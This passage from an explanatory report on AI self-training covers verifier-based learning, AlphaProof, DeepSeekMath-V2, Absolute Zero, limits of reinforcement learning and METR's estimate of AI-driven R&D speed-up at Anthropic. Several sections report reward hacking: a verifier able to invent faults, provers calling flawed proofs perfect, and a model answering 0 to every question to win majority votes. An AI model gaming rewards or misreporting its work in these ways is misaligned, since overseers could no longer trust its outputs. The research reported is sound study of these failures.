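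The same model then learns to produce the explanation from the question alone. At every token, training moves its probabilities towards those it had when it could see the hints. If it gave a token a probability of 90% with the hints and 40% without them, training pushes the 40% towards 90%. The hints serve as the amplification step and the training as the distillation step. The model gets target probabilities for each token, as AlphaGo Zero did for each move.

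Mitra and Ulukus tried a single round of their method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small 3-billion-parameter model, using only 256 school word problems. Their method beat GRPO by 10.6 percentage points on a set of 500 competition problems and by 10 points on the 2024 AIME, a difference of only about three problems out of 30. An explanation with bad reasoning and a correct final answer would still pass, so their claim that the method rules out cheating on the reward is too strong.

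### A proof checker: AlphaProof

Most of mathematics requires proofs, which can't be checked against a list of final answers. Lean, the proof-checking program mentioned earlier, can check every step if both the statement and the proof are written in its formal language. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used Lean to train AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system modelled on AlphaZero.

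A Lean proof is usually a series of commands called tactics. To prove that there is a prime number larger than n, one can start with a tactic that introduces p, the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. It then remains to prove that p is prime and larger than n. After each tactic, Lean either shows what is left to prove or reports an error. Proving a theorem therefore resembles playing a game in which tactics are moves, and a search can look ahead through possible sequences of them.

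AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. At each stage of a proof, it suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A search guided by the network tries the tactics in Lean, and the network then trains on the results, much as AlphaGo Zero's network did.

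Unlike moves in Go, some tactics split a goal into parts, all of which need a proof. AlphaProof scores such a position by the part that needs the most steps. If one part needs 3 more steps and the other 8, the position counts as 8 steps from the end, not 11. This encourages the system to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

The other difference is that a Go program can start every game from the same empty board, while a prover needs millions of different problems, and people had written far too few in Lean. The researchers therefore trained a language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. It turned about a million problems into about 80 million formal statements by producing many versions of them. Some translations were wrong. For instance, leaving out the condition that a number is positive can make a true statement false. But AlphaProof tried to prove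 or disprove each statement, and Lean could check the result either way, so even a mistranslated problem gave it practice.

The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. The finished system could solve about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search. As in Go, the network had learned to find directly much of what had previously required a long search.

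For the hardest problems, AlphaProof can also train while it works on them. It generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, practises on them, and then returns to the original. Hubert and colleagues measured how much this and longer searches helped on problems held back from training. They used past olympiad problems, excluding geometry, and problems from the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates:

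| Average computation per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier system in the comparison had solved 5.3% of the Putnam problems, so even two minutes of search was a large advance. But the result in the last row of the table took 360,000 times as much computation as the first, for only about double the score.

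In July 2024 the researchers tried AlphaProof on that year's olympiad. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of these required an answer as well as a proof, so another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. It solved three of the five problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

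The comparison with human contestants favors AlphaProof in one respect, because each of its three solutions took two to three days, far longer than contestants have. It also failed on both problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Combinatorics was a weakness on past olympiads too, where it eventually solved only 20% of those problems, compared with more than 70% in algebra and number theory.

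### A learned verifier: DeepSeekMath-V2

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, which no program can check with certainty. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to check such proofs and used it to train another model to write them. Both models were trained from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Base, a later DeepSeek base model.

The researchers collected 17,503 proof problems from olympiads and similar contests and had a model attempt them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the attempts, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to those with minor errors, and 0 to those that were fundamentally wrong. The researchers then trained the verifier to list the faults in a proof and predict its score. The verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematicians' score and s′ was the verifier's prediction.

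The verifier could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof a low score and making up the faults. The researchers trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. After this judgment was added to the reward, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's reports on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for the proofs were as accurate as before.

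The prover had to write a proof and then mark its own work. When the researchers had simply asked a model to do both, it tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found mistakes. They therefore rewarded honest marking as well as good proofs. If the output had the right format, the reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the prover gave itself, and m is the quality of its self-assessment. A prover that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect gets 0. If it admits the proof is worthless and explains why, it gets up to 0.24. A proof with minor errors is worth up to 0.62 with honest marking, but at most 0.50 if the prover claims full marks. Only a correct proof that the prover recognises as correct can earn the full reward of 1. The best strategy is therefore to find and fix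 mistakes before finishing.

The verifier needs to train on the prover's newest proofs to keep up as the prover improves, and those proofs need scores. Shao and colleagues automated the scoring by having the verifier examine each proof many times. Whenever it reported a fault, they checked several more times whether the fault was real. A proof got a low score if enough of the reports held up, and full marks if none did. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic scores replaced human scoring entirely, and they agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

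Repeated checking works because confirming a fault is easier than finding it. If a verifier detects a subtle mistake only 5% of the time, 64 independent attempts have about a 96% chance of catching it at least once. But the method depends on there being few kinds of mistakes that the verifier can never detect.

The finished model used a great deal of computation on each contest problem, writing 64 proofs and examining each one 64 times. It then used the reported faults to write improved versions, and repeated this until a proof passed all 64 examinations or it reached 16 rounds. Mathematicians marked the best proofs, so the contest results don't rely on the model's assessment of its own work. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored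 90. As with AlphaProof, the human contestants had far fewer attempts.

Shao and colleagues also report that the model, with a single attempt at each problem, outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school competition. This is weaker evidence, because their own verifier graded the answers and the model had been trained to score well with an earlier version of that verifier.

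### Self-invented tasks: Absolute Zero

All of these systems practised on problems that came from people. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model invent its own problems. They mainly used two models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B and a version specialised in programming. Each model both proposed and solved tasks, and the programming language Python supplied the right answers.

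Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, with one missing. Suppose the model proposes a program that doubles a number and adds 3, with the input 5. Python runs it and gets 13. The model may then have to work out the output, given the program and the input, or find an input that makes the program return 13. In the third kind of task, it is given several inputs with their outputs, such as 1 with 5 and 5 with 13, and must write a program that also works on hidden examples. Before accepting a task, the system checks that the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky commands, and gives the same result twice.

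A model that chooses its own tasks could make them all trivial. To prevent this, the researchers had it attempt each new task several times, and based the proposer's reward on the share of attempts that succeeded, r̄:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proposer gets a reward of 0.75 if two of eight attempts succeed, and nothing if all eight succeed or all eight fail. The reward is therefore highest for tasks the model can solve only occasionally, and such tasks become harder as it improves. This gives the model something like the evenly matched opponent that a Go program has in self-play.

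The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. Training raised the programming model's average score on standard tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 selected problems, scored 48.6%. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9% to 39.1% even though all the practice tasks were about code. Models that others had trained on human-selected programming problems improved by less than one point in mathematics on average.

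Some of the results behind the overall average favour human problems. In mathematics alone, several models trained on human-selected problems did better, with the best scoring 45.8%. When Zhao and colleagues started from a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, their method raised the average by 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 for a method that used human-selected problems. Self-invented tasks can replace human ones, but they were not clearly better for every model or subject.

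Larger models gained more. The average rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the two larger models were still improving after 200 steps, while the smallest had levelled off. Python's answers were correct throughout, but how useful a task was for learning depended on the model that proposed it. This may explain why stronger models benefited more.

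### Slow checks and unreliable checks

These loops need very large numbers of checks. Guo and colleagues made little use of reinforcement learning for software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long, and DeepSeek-R1 was not much better at software engineering than the earlier DeepSeek-V3. If every check took an hour, checking R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers would take about 600 years of machine time. Thousands of machines could share the work, but running them would cost far more than comparing a number with a list. The same problem arises for any long task whose result appears only at the end.

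No rule can determine whether an essay is good, so for writing and similar tasks Guo and colleagues used a network trained to predict which of two answers is better. With too much training on this network's scores, the model learned to exploit the network's mistakes, getting higher scores without giving better answers. They therefore used the scores as rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

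DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a learned check can support far more training than this. But proofs suit the method unusually well, because an argument either has a gap or doesn't, and mathematicians largely agree about which. If one reviewer calls an essay dull, a second reviewer can't confirm the fault in the same way. Extending the method to such work would require some other way to check the verifier's judgments.

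### The human starting point

Names such as "R1-Zero" and "Absolute Zero" recall AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves, but none of these language models started from scratch. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was built, had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, including a good deal of mathematics and code and some pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues think this training is why the model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. The "Zero" in R1-Zero means only that the model saw no further examples of reasoning after that training.

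Zelikman and colleagues couldn't get the STaR loop to work with GPT-2, an older and weaker model, even on simple addition. AlphaProof imitated human proofs before it searched for its own, and the programming model in Absolute Zero already scored 56.6% on coding tests before it generated any tasks. The experiments show that a model which has learned from human text can make large gains by practising on its own work where checking is reliable, but not that it could do so without the human text.

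## Experiments on limits: does self-training add ability or only bring it out?

A language model that practises on checked answers scores much higher. It may have learned to do something new, or it may just do reliably what it could already do occasionally. The difference matters for bootstrapping, because a process that only brings out existing ability can't improve the model further once all of that ability is out.

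### One attempt or many

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving the untrained model more attempts. They compared the models by pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first on 10% of attempts and the second on 2%, so with one attempt at each it scores 6% on average. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and the second never, for an average of 45%. But if each problem gets 100 attempts and one success is enough, the base model scores about 93% on average, because it almost certainly solves the first and has an 87% chance of solving the second. The trained model scores 50%, because it still never solves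 the second.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in nearly every comparison they made. They compared base models with up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH:

| Problems | Attempts | Base model | After 150 steps | After 450 steps |
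|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, used in training | 1 | 9.9% | 26.1% | 42.5% |
| Omni-MATH, used in training | 256 | 67.2% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| Omni-MATH, new | 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 28.3% |
| Omni-MATH, new | 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 63.9% |
| MATH500, new | 1 | 34.5% | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| MATH500, new | 256 | 96.2% | 97.2% | 95.4% |

Training greatly raised the model's score on a single attempt, but afterwards it solved fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each, even among the problems it had practised on. In another comparison, on the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

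Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' ways of reasoning were already present in the base models. In support, they showed that the base model assigned very high probability to the trained model's solutions. But they used only two problems, with 16 solutions to each, which is little support for a claim about all reasoning. The comparison of which problems each model solved is better evidence.

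Distillation gave a different result. A model of similar size trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions did better than its base model, however many attempts each was given. So a small network has room for more ability, but here it came from a much larger model.

This kind of training has no obvious ceiling in Go, and Yue and colleagues suggest why language models differ. Imitating human writing gives a language model its starting point but also keeps it close to what it already writes, because most departures from that are nonsense and earn no reward. The training methods used on language models also lack AlphaGo Zero's search and only choose among answers that the model wrote unaided.

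### Right answers from bad reasoning

A model given many attempts can also get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would find the right answer to about 64% of the problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct.

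They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and had another language model check each solution several times. The base model caught up on the ordinary measure as the number of attempts grew, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the stricter one for the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The gap was smaller on two easier sets of problems, and there was none on a set with many physics questions.

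Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. Let c be the share of solutions with correct reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and flawed reasoning with probability β. With many attempts per problem, the average advantage in GRPO, the training method behind R1-Zero, is then

$$\frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \;\text{ for correct reasoning,} \qquad \frac{-c\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \;\text{ for flawed reasoning,}$$

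where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If c is 30%, α is 90% and β is 20%, these come to about +1.0 and −0.4, so training favours correct reasoning although nobody checks it. But when c is zero, there is no correct reasoning to favour. The theorem therefore explains how good reasoning becomes more common, and leaves open whether a model can acquire reasoning it never produced before.

Luck can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results either. They read the base model's solutions to the AIME problems it solved least often and found correct reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess would have to pass every test.

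### Gains hidden by losses

Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had used too few kinds of problems and had stopped training before the models really began to explore. In 2025, their experiment ProRL continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. According to Wen and colleagues, this produced new patterns of reasoning, but the model also lost some ability as measured by pass@k.

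However, longer training on the same problems can lower a model's score when it gets many attempts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, its average score on two harder tests hardly changed with a single attempt, from 37.3% to 37.7%, but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts.

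Their explanation is that the model makes only eight attempts at each problem during training. If one of the eight succeeds, the model's success rate on that problem is probably near 1 in 8, and at that rate it would almost never fail 256 times in a row. Further practice on the problem therefore can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it does make the model's answers less varied, which can stop it from solving other problems. Only practice on problems the model fails all eight times could raise pass@256 much, and standard GRPO learns nothing from those because all eight answers get the same reward.

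Chen and colleagues found that early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total fell. Part of the gain may be chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts still has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. In a second experiment, which is harder to dismiss, the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, by making the wrong answers less probable. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on the difficult tests.

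They turned this into a training method that mostly ignores problems the model can already solve. On the 2025 AIME, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% (from 16 problems to 19), while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 14 problems. On three larger tests, the new method kept pass@256 within half a percentage point of the base model's. The method clearly prevents losses, but there is still little evidence that it adds much ability.

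Adding a few outside examples seems to help more than self-training alone. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that the model could barely solve or just failed to solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions, and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5. The gain is large for so few examples, but the teacher supplied the ideas the models lacked.

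Extra computation is most useful on problems a model solves only occasionally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts add little if the first answer is already right. A model that has lost its rare successes is therefore a worse starting point for amplification, even if it does better on a single attempt.

### Learning to combine skills

A task can be new even when all its parts are familiar. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a 2026 paper by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, tests this with simple functions that change strings of letters. Suppose g repeats the first letter of a word and f reverses the word. A model that knows both should be able to work out that f(g(x)) turns "cat" first into "ccat" and then into "tacc". There are soon too many such combinations to learn one by one. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses 21 of these functions, which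 make 441 ordered pairs and more than 4 million chains of five.

Lifan Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine functions it already knows. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used their 24 functions in new experiments, and reinforcement learning again improved results on chains of different lengths. In this work, an ability counts as new if the model can handle combinations it couldn't before, even if it already knew each step.

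*Composition-RL* (2026) found a similar effect in ordinary mathematics. It joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Models trained on these pairs were much better at chains of three than models trained on the original problems. The score rose from 40.3% to 69.4% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58.5% to 78.4% for one with 30 billion.

Other experiments found limits. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models were trained to solve chains of algebra problems. Models that had seen worked examples of two-part chains before reinforcement learning learned to solve chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, models didn't improve at all, although they could solve each part separately. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models often scored above 69% on two mathematical skills separately but still failed when a problem needed both. Their scores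 stayed near zero on problems that required a new kind of strategy.

These results may be consistent if reinforcement learning can extend a model's habit of combining skills, but only when the model already combines them occasionally. How the skills fit together also matters. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which a model must reach a target by doing arithmetic with given numbers. Some solutions are balanced, such as (2 + 5) × (3 + 4) = 49, which splits into two equal parts. Others are nested, such as 2 + (3 × (4 + 5)) = 29, where each step sits inside the next. Models learned the balanced form first and remained unreliable on the nested one. They also learned to solve larger puzzles and puzzles with solution shapes they hadn't trained on.

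Much of the dispute comes from treating an ability as either new or not. By Yue and colleagues' measure, whether an ability counts as new depends on how many attempts the base model gets, and they acknowledge that random typing would eventually produce any solution. A model that gets each step of a task right half the time completes ten steps about once in 1,000 attempts, and thirty steps about once in a billion. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it completes all thirty steps 74% of the time, so a task that was out of reach in practice becomes achievable without the model learning any new step.

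That kind of gain can keep a bootstrapping loop going, because a model that is reliable on short tasks will sometimes succeed at longer ones and can learn from those successes. The falling pass@256 scores are a concern, because the next round can learn only from problems the model still sometimes solves. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth the size of R1-Zero, so it is uncertain how far either result applies to the largest models.

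### Voting on the right answer

All these models trained on problems with known answers. When the answers aren't known, a model can write many answers to a question and treat the most common one as correct. *TTRL* (2025) rewards a model for matching that answer, and reports that the trained model can become more accurate than the original model's majority vote. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) expects the method to help as long as the majority answer is more likely to be correct than a typical single answer.

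The loop cannot detect when the majority is wrong. A common mistake can win the vote, and training then makes it more common until the right answer disappears. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that continued training on such votes drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. The proof treats each question separately, and TTRL probably did better than this suggests because practice on some questions improved the answers to others.

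A model can win every vote even more easily by giving the same answer to everything. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows a small model doing this after 846 steps of training on science questions. Asked how much sugar a solution needs, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, after deriving the right formula. All its attempts agreed, so it got full reward. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), training on majority votes ended in a sharp decline for all three models tested, while a variant that also used reworded questions remained stable.

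*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides errors in majority-vote labels into those caused by taking too few samples and those that would remain with unlimited samples. Taking more samples reduces the first kind, but the second generally can't be identified without outside information.

### Models that set and mark their own work

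R-Zero also has a model write its own questions, with one copy, the challenger, inventing them and another, the solver, learning to answer them. It has no outside source of answers, unlike Absolute Zero, which also invents its tasks but uses Python to get the answers. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the challenger some human-written examples and adds human problems to the solver's practice, to keep the two from drifting.

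The gains in such loops tend to come early. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a model to search for information and answer questions that another copy of it proposes. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters reached their best performance within about 50 steps of the first round. Results in the second round varied with model size, and later rounds added little or nothing.

A model can also score its own answers to open-ended requests. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write and score several answers to each prompt, then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring ones. Over three rounds, it improved at both following instructions and judging answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another language model compares answers, it beat many systems of the time, including an early version of GPT-4.

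Later experiments with the same approach give a less encouraging picture of what happens after the first rounds. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) measured how often the model's answers won on AlpacaEval, corrected for their length. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) measured how often the model's judgments agreed with people's, and also tried training the model to judge its own judgments:

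| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that win, Llama-3-8B | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% | – |
| Answers that win, Zephyr-7B | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% | – |
| Agreement with people, self-rewarding | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| Agreement with people, judgments also trained | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |

Training the judge helped in the second round, but the benefit then shrank. The later drop in the first two rows may come partly from using the same prompts in every round. Even so, a judge is a weak guide to further progress if its agreement with people stays near 60% while the answers change. *J-Zero* (2026) therefore trains the judge together with the challenger and the solver. The judge is then no longer a fixed limit, but it still learns from comparisons made inside the loop, so an error that all three share can persist.

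### Model collapse

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues pointed out a more basic danger. They trained each generation of models on text written by the generation before it. Genewein and colleagues note that this kind of repeated training leads to a plateau and even to steadily worse models, which researchers call model collapse.

When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare material is lost first. If a fact appears in 1% of sentences, a sample of 100 sentences has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model trained only on a sample without the fact can't learn it, and neither can any model trained only on that model's output. Small errors also accumulate, because each generation reproduces the errors of the last and adds its own.

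Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that keeping the original data, and adding generated text to it, prevents the collapse. A simple case shows why. Suppose the model only has to learn an average from n measurements with standard deviation σ, and each later generation learns from n values that the previous one produced. After t generations, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,t \;\text{ if new data replace the old,} \qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{t^2}\right) \;\text{ if all data are kept.}$$

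After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the original in the first case and about 1.6 times in the second, where it never exceeds 1.65 times. New errors matter less and less in the second case because they make up a shrinking share of the data.

Keeping the old data prevents decline but doesn't by itself improve the model. In the selection formula, training on everything a model writes is like using a verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Successful loops check or improve the output before training on it, as STaR did. Genewein and colleagues think searching for better answers and distilling them, much as AlphaZero did, might supply enough good data to keep training ever larger models. For loops of this kind, the 2024 collapse experiments are mainly a warning against skipping selection.

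### The abstraction barrier

Even perfect selection might not be enough if a model can't form new concepts. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis from their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Human writing already contains ideas such as force and causality, which people took a very long time to extract from experience. A model can learn these ideas and combine them very quickly, but Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover basic new ones. He thinks that takes an agent that has experiences and can connect symbols to the physical world.

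Genewein and colleagues illustrate the worry by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton in that text. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. They are probably right about a single model working from text alone, but no scientist of that time could have done it either. People needed two more centuries of experiments and new mathematics. A fairer comparison would let the model run experiments and build on its own results.

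Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a more modest test of whether an AI could come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had. In 2025 he said the answer was clearly no. Researchers have since built models that could help with such a test. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one whose training text stops about two years before Einstein published the theory. The main difficulty is keeping later knowledge out, so the developers checked the model with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025.

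Whether AI has already crossed the barrier depends on what counts as a new concept. Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's three levels of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing space of ideas, and creating a new space. They place AI's achievements so far, including its proofs of new theorems, mostly in the first two. For example, AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol surprised experts but was a move in a game that people had invented.

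AlphaZero is a harder case for the hypothesis. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes how Schut and colleagues found chess concepts in AlphaZero that were new to grandmasters, then taught the grandmasters those concepts. AlphaZero had learned without human games, so it can't have taken the concepts from people. This shows that a program can form useful abstractions that its makers never gave it. But people did supply the rules of chess, and discovering the idea of a force from raw observations would be a much larger step.

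Genewein and colleagues offer two ways past the barrier. The first is to use large groups of AI systems, which might achieve far more than people even if each system stayed near human level. This would work best for problems that can be solved with existing concepts, since copies of a model share its gaps. The second is to have AI systems learn by interacting with the world, so that they can form concepts from raw data and test them.

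Learning from the world would be slower than learning from text. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI may propose a new physical law in moments, but that doesn't speed up chemical reactions or biological processes. If progress depends on new concepts learned from the world, it may be only as fast as the experiments. Mathematics is partly exempt because checking a proof doesn't require waiting for a physical process.

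## Observation of AI companies: systems that help to build their successors

The second route to stronger AI is for AI systems to do the work of AI researchers. Most of the evidence comes from inside a few companies, whose models now write training code, run experiments and analyse the results. Outsiders can't repeat these observations as they could an experiment on an open model, so what they can learn depends largely on whom the companies let in and what those people can publish.

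The closest look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers studied how far AI had sped up Anthropic's own research and development (R&D). Anthropic showed them test scores for unreleased models, data on training computation and the efficiency of its algorithms, staff surveys, and counts of the code its teams produced. The researchers also interviewed about 15 key staff, but the interviews left out the most sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data.

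### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The main public measure in the assessment is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. The research group Epoch AI created the original index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

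Anthropic had published a lower estimate, 1.7, with its model Haiku 5.5. The difference comes from newer models it had not released. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October 2026. Anyone who follows only the released models will notice a change of pace some months late.

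Drawing on everything its researchers saw, METR also thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. A doubling was more than many people expected. Improvements usually get harder to find, and much of the progress in AI has come from using more computing power, so other inputs would have to grow a lot to double the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

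The index favours well-specified tasks, whose answers are easy to check and on which reinforcement learning works best. A company could double its progress on these tasks while improving much more slowly at work that nobody can grade. The estimate would also be too high if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, which METR considers possible. But the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects.

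Readers can't settle these questions themselves because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's researchers acknowledge that the public has to rely on their judgement more than is ideal, and that much of the missing evidence has several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make the work harder to check in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

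That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it means readers have to rely on METR's independence to trust the estimate. There is some evidence that METR is independent. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. It also reports that a separate METR review found that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration.

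### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Progress can speed up without AI systems doing AI research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score from any company began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. A change in training methods can apparently almost double the pace, so we can't determine the cause of a speedup from the scores alone.

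METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the later speed-up at Anthropic. Its researchers guess that by October 2026 using AI in R&D accounted for about 80% of the increase in pace, though they are very uncertain and think other causes played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls on the company's Slack, people using its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's productivity doesn't show how fast the whole company is moving. In a review published that May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic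 staff survey for its sample size and question framing.

People can even be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all. In a 2025 trial, which Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* summarises, METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Afterwards they believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had added 19%. The models in that trial are now long out of date, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data in which AI probably does speed programmers up. The trial is therefore mainly useful for showing that self-reports can be unreliable.

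Even if the staff were right, a twelvefold gain for each person could fit with a doubling for the company. Suppose AI speeds up a share f of the work in a project by a factor s and leaves the rest as slow as before. The whole project then speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

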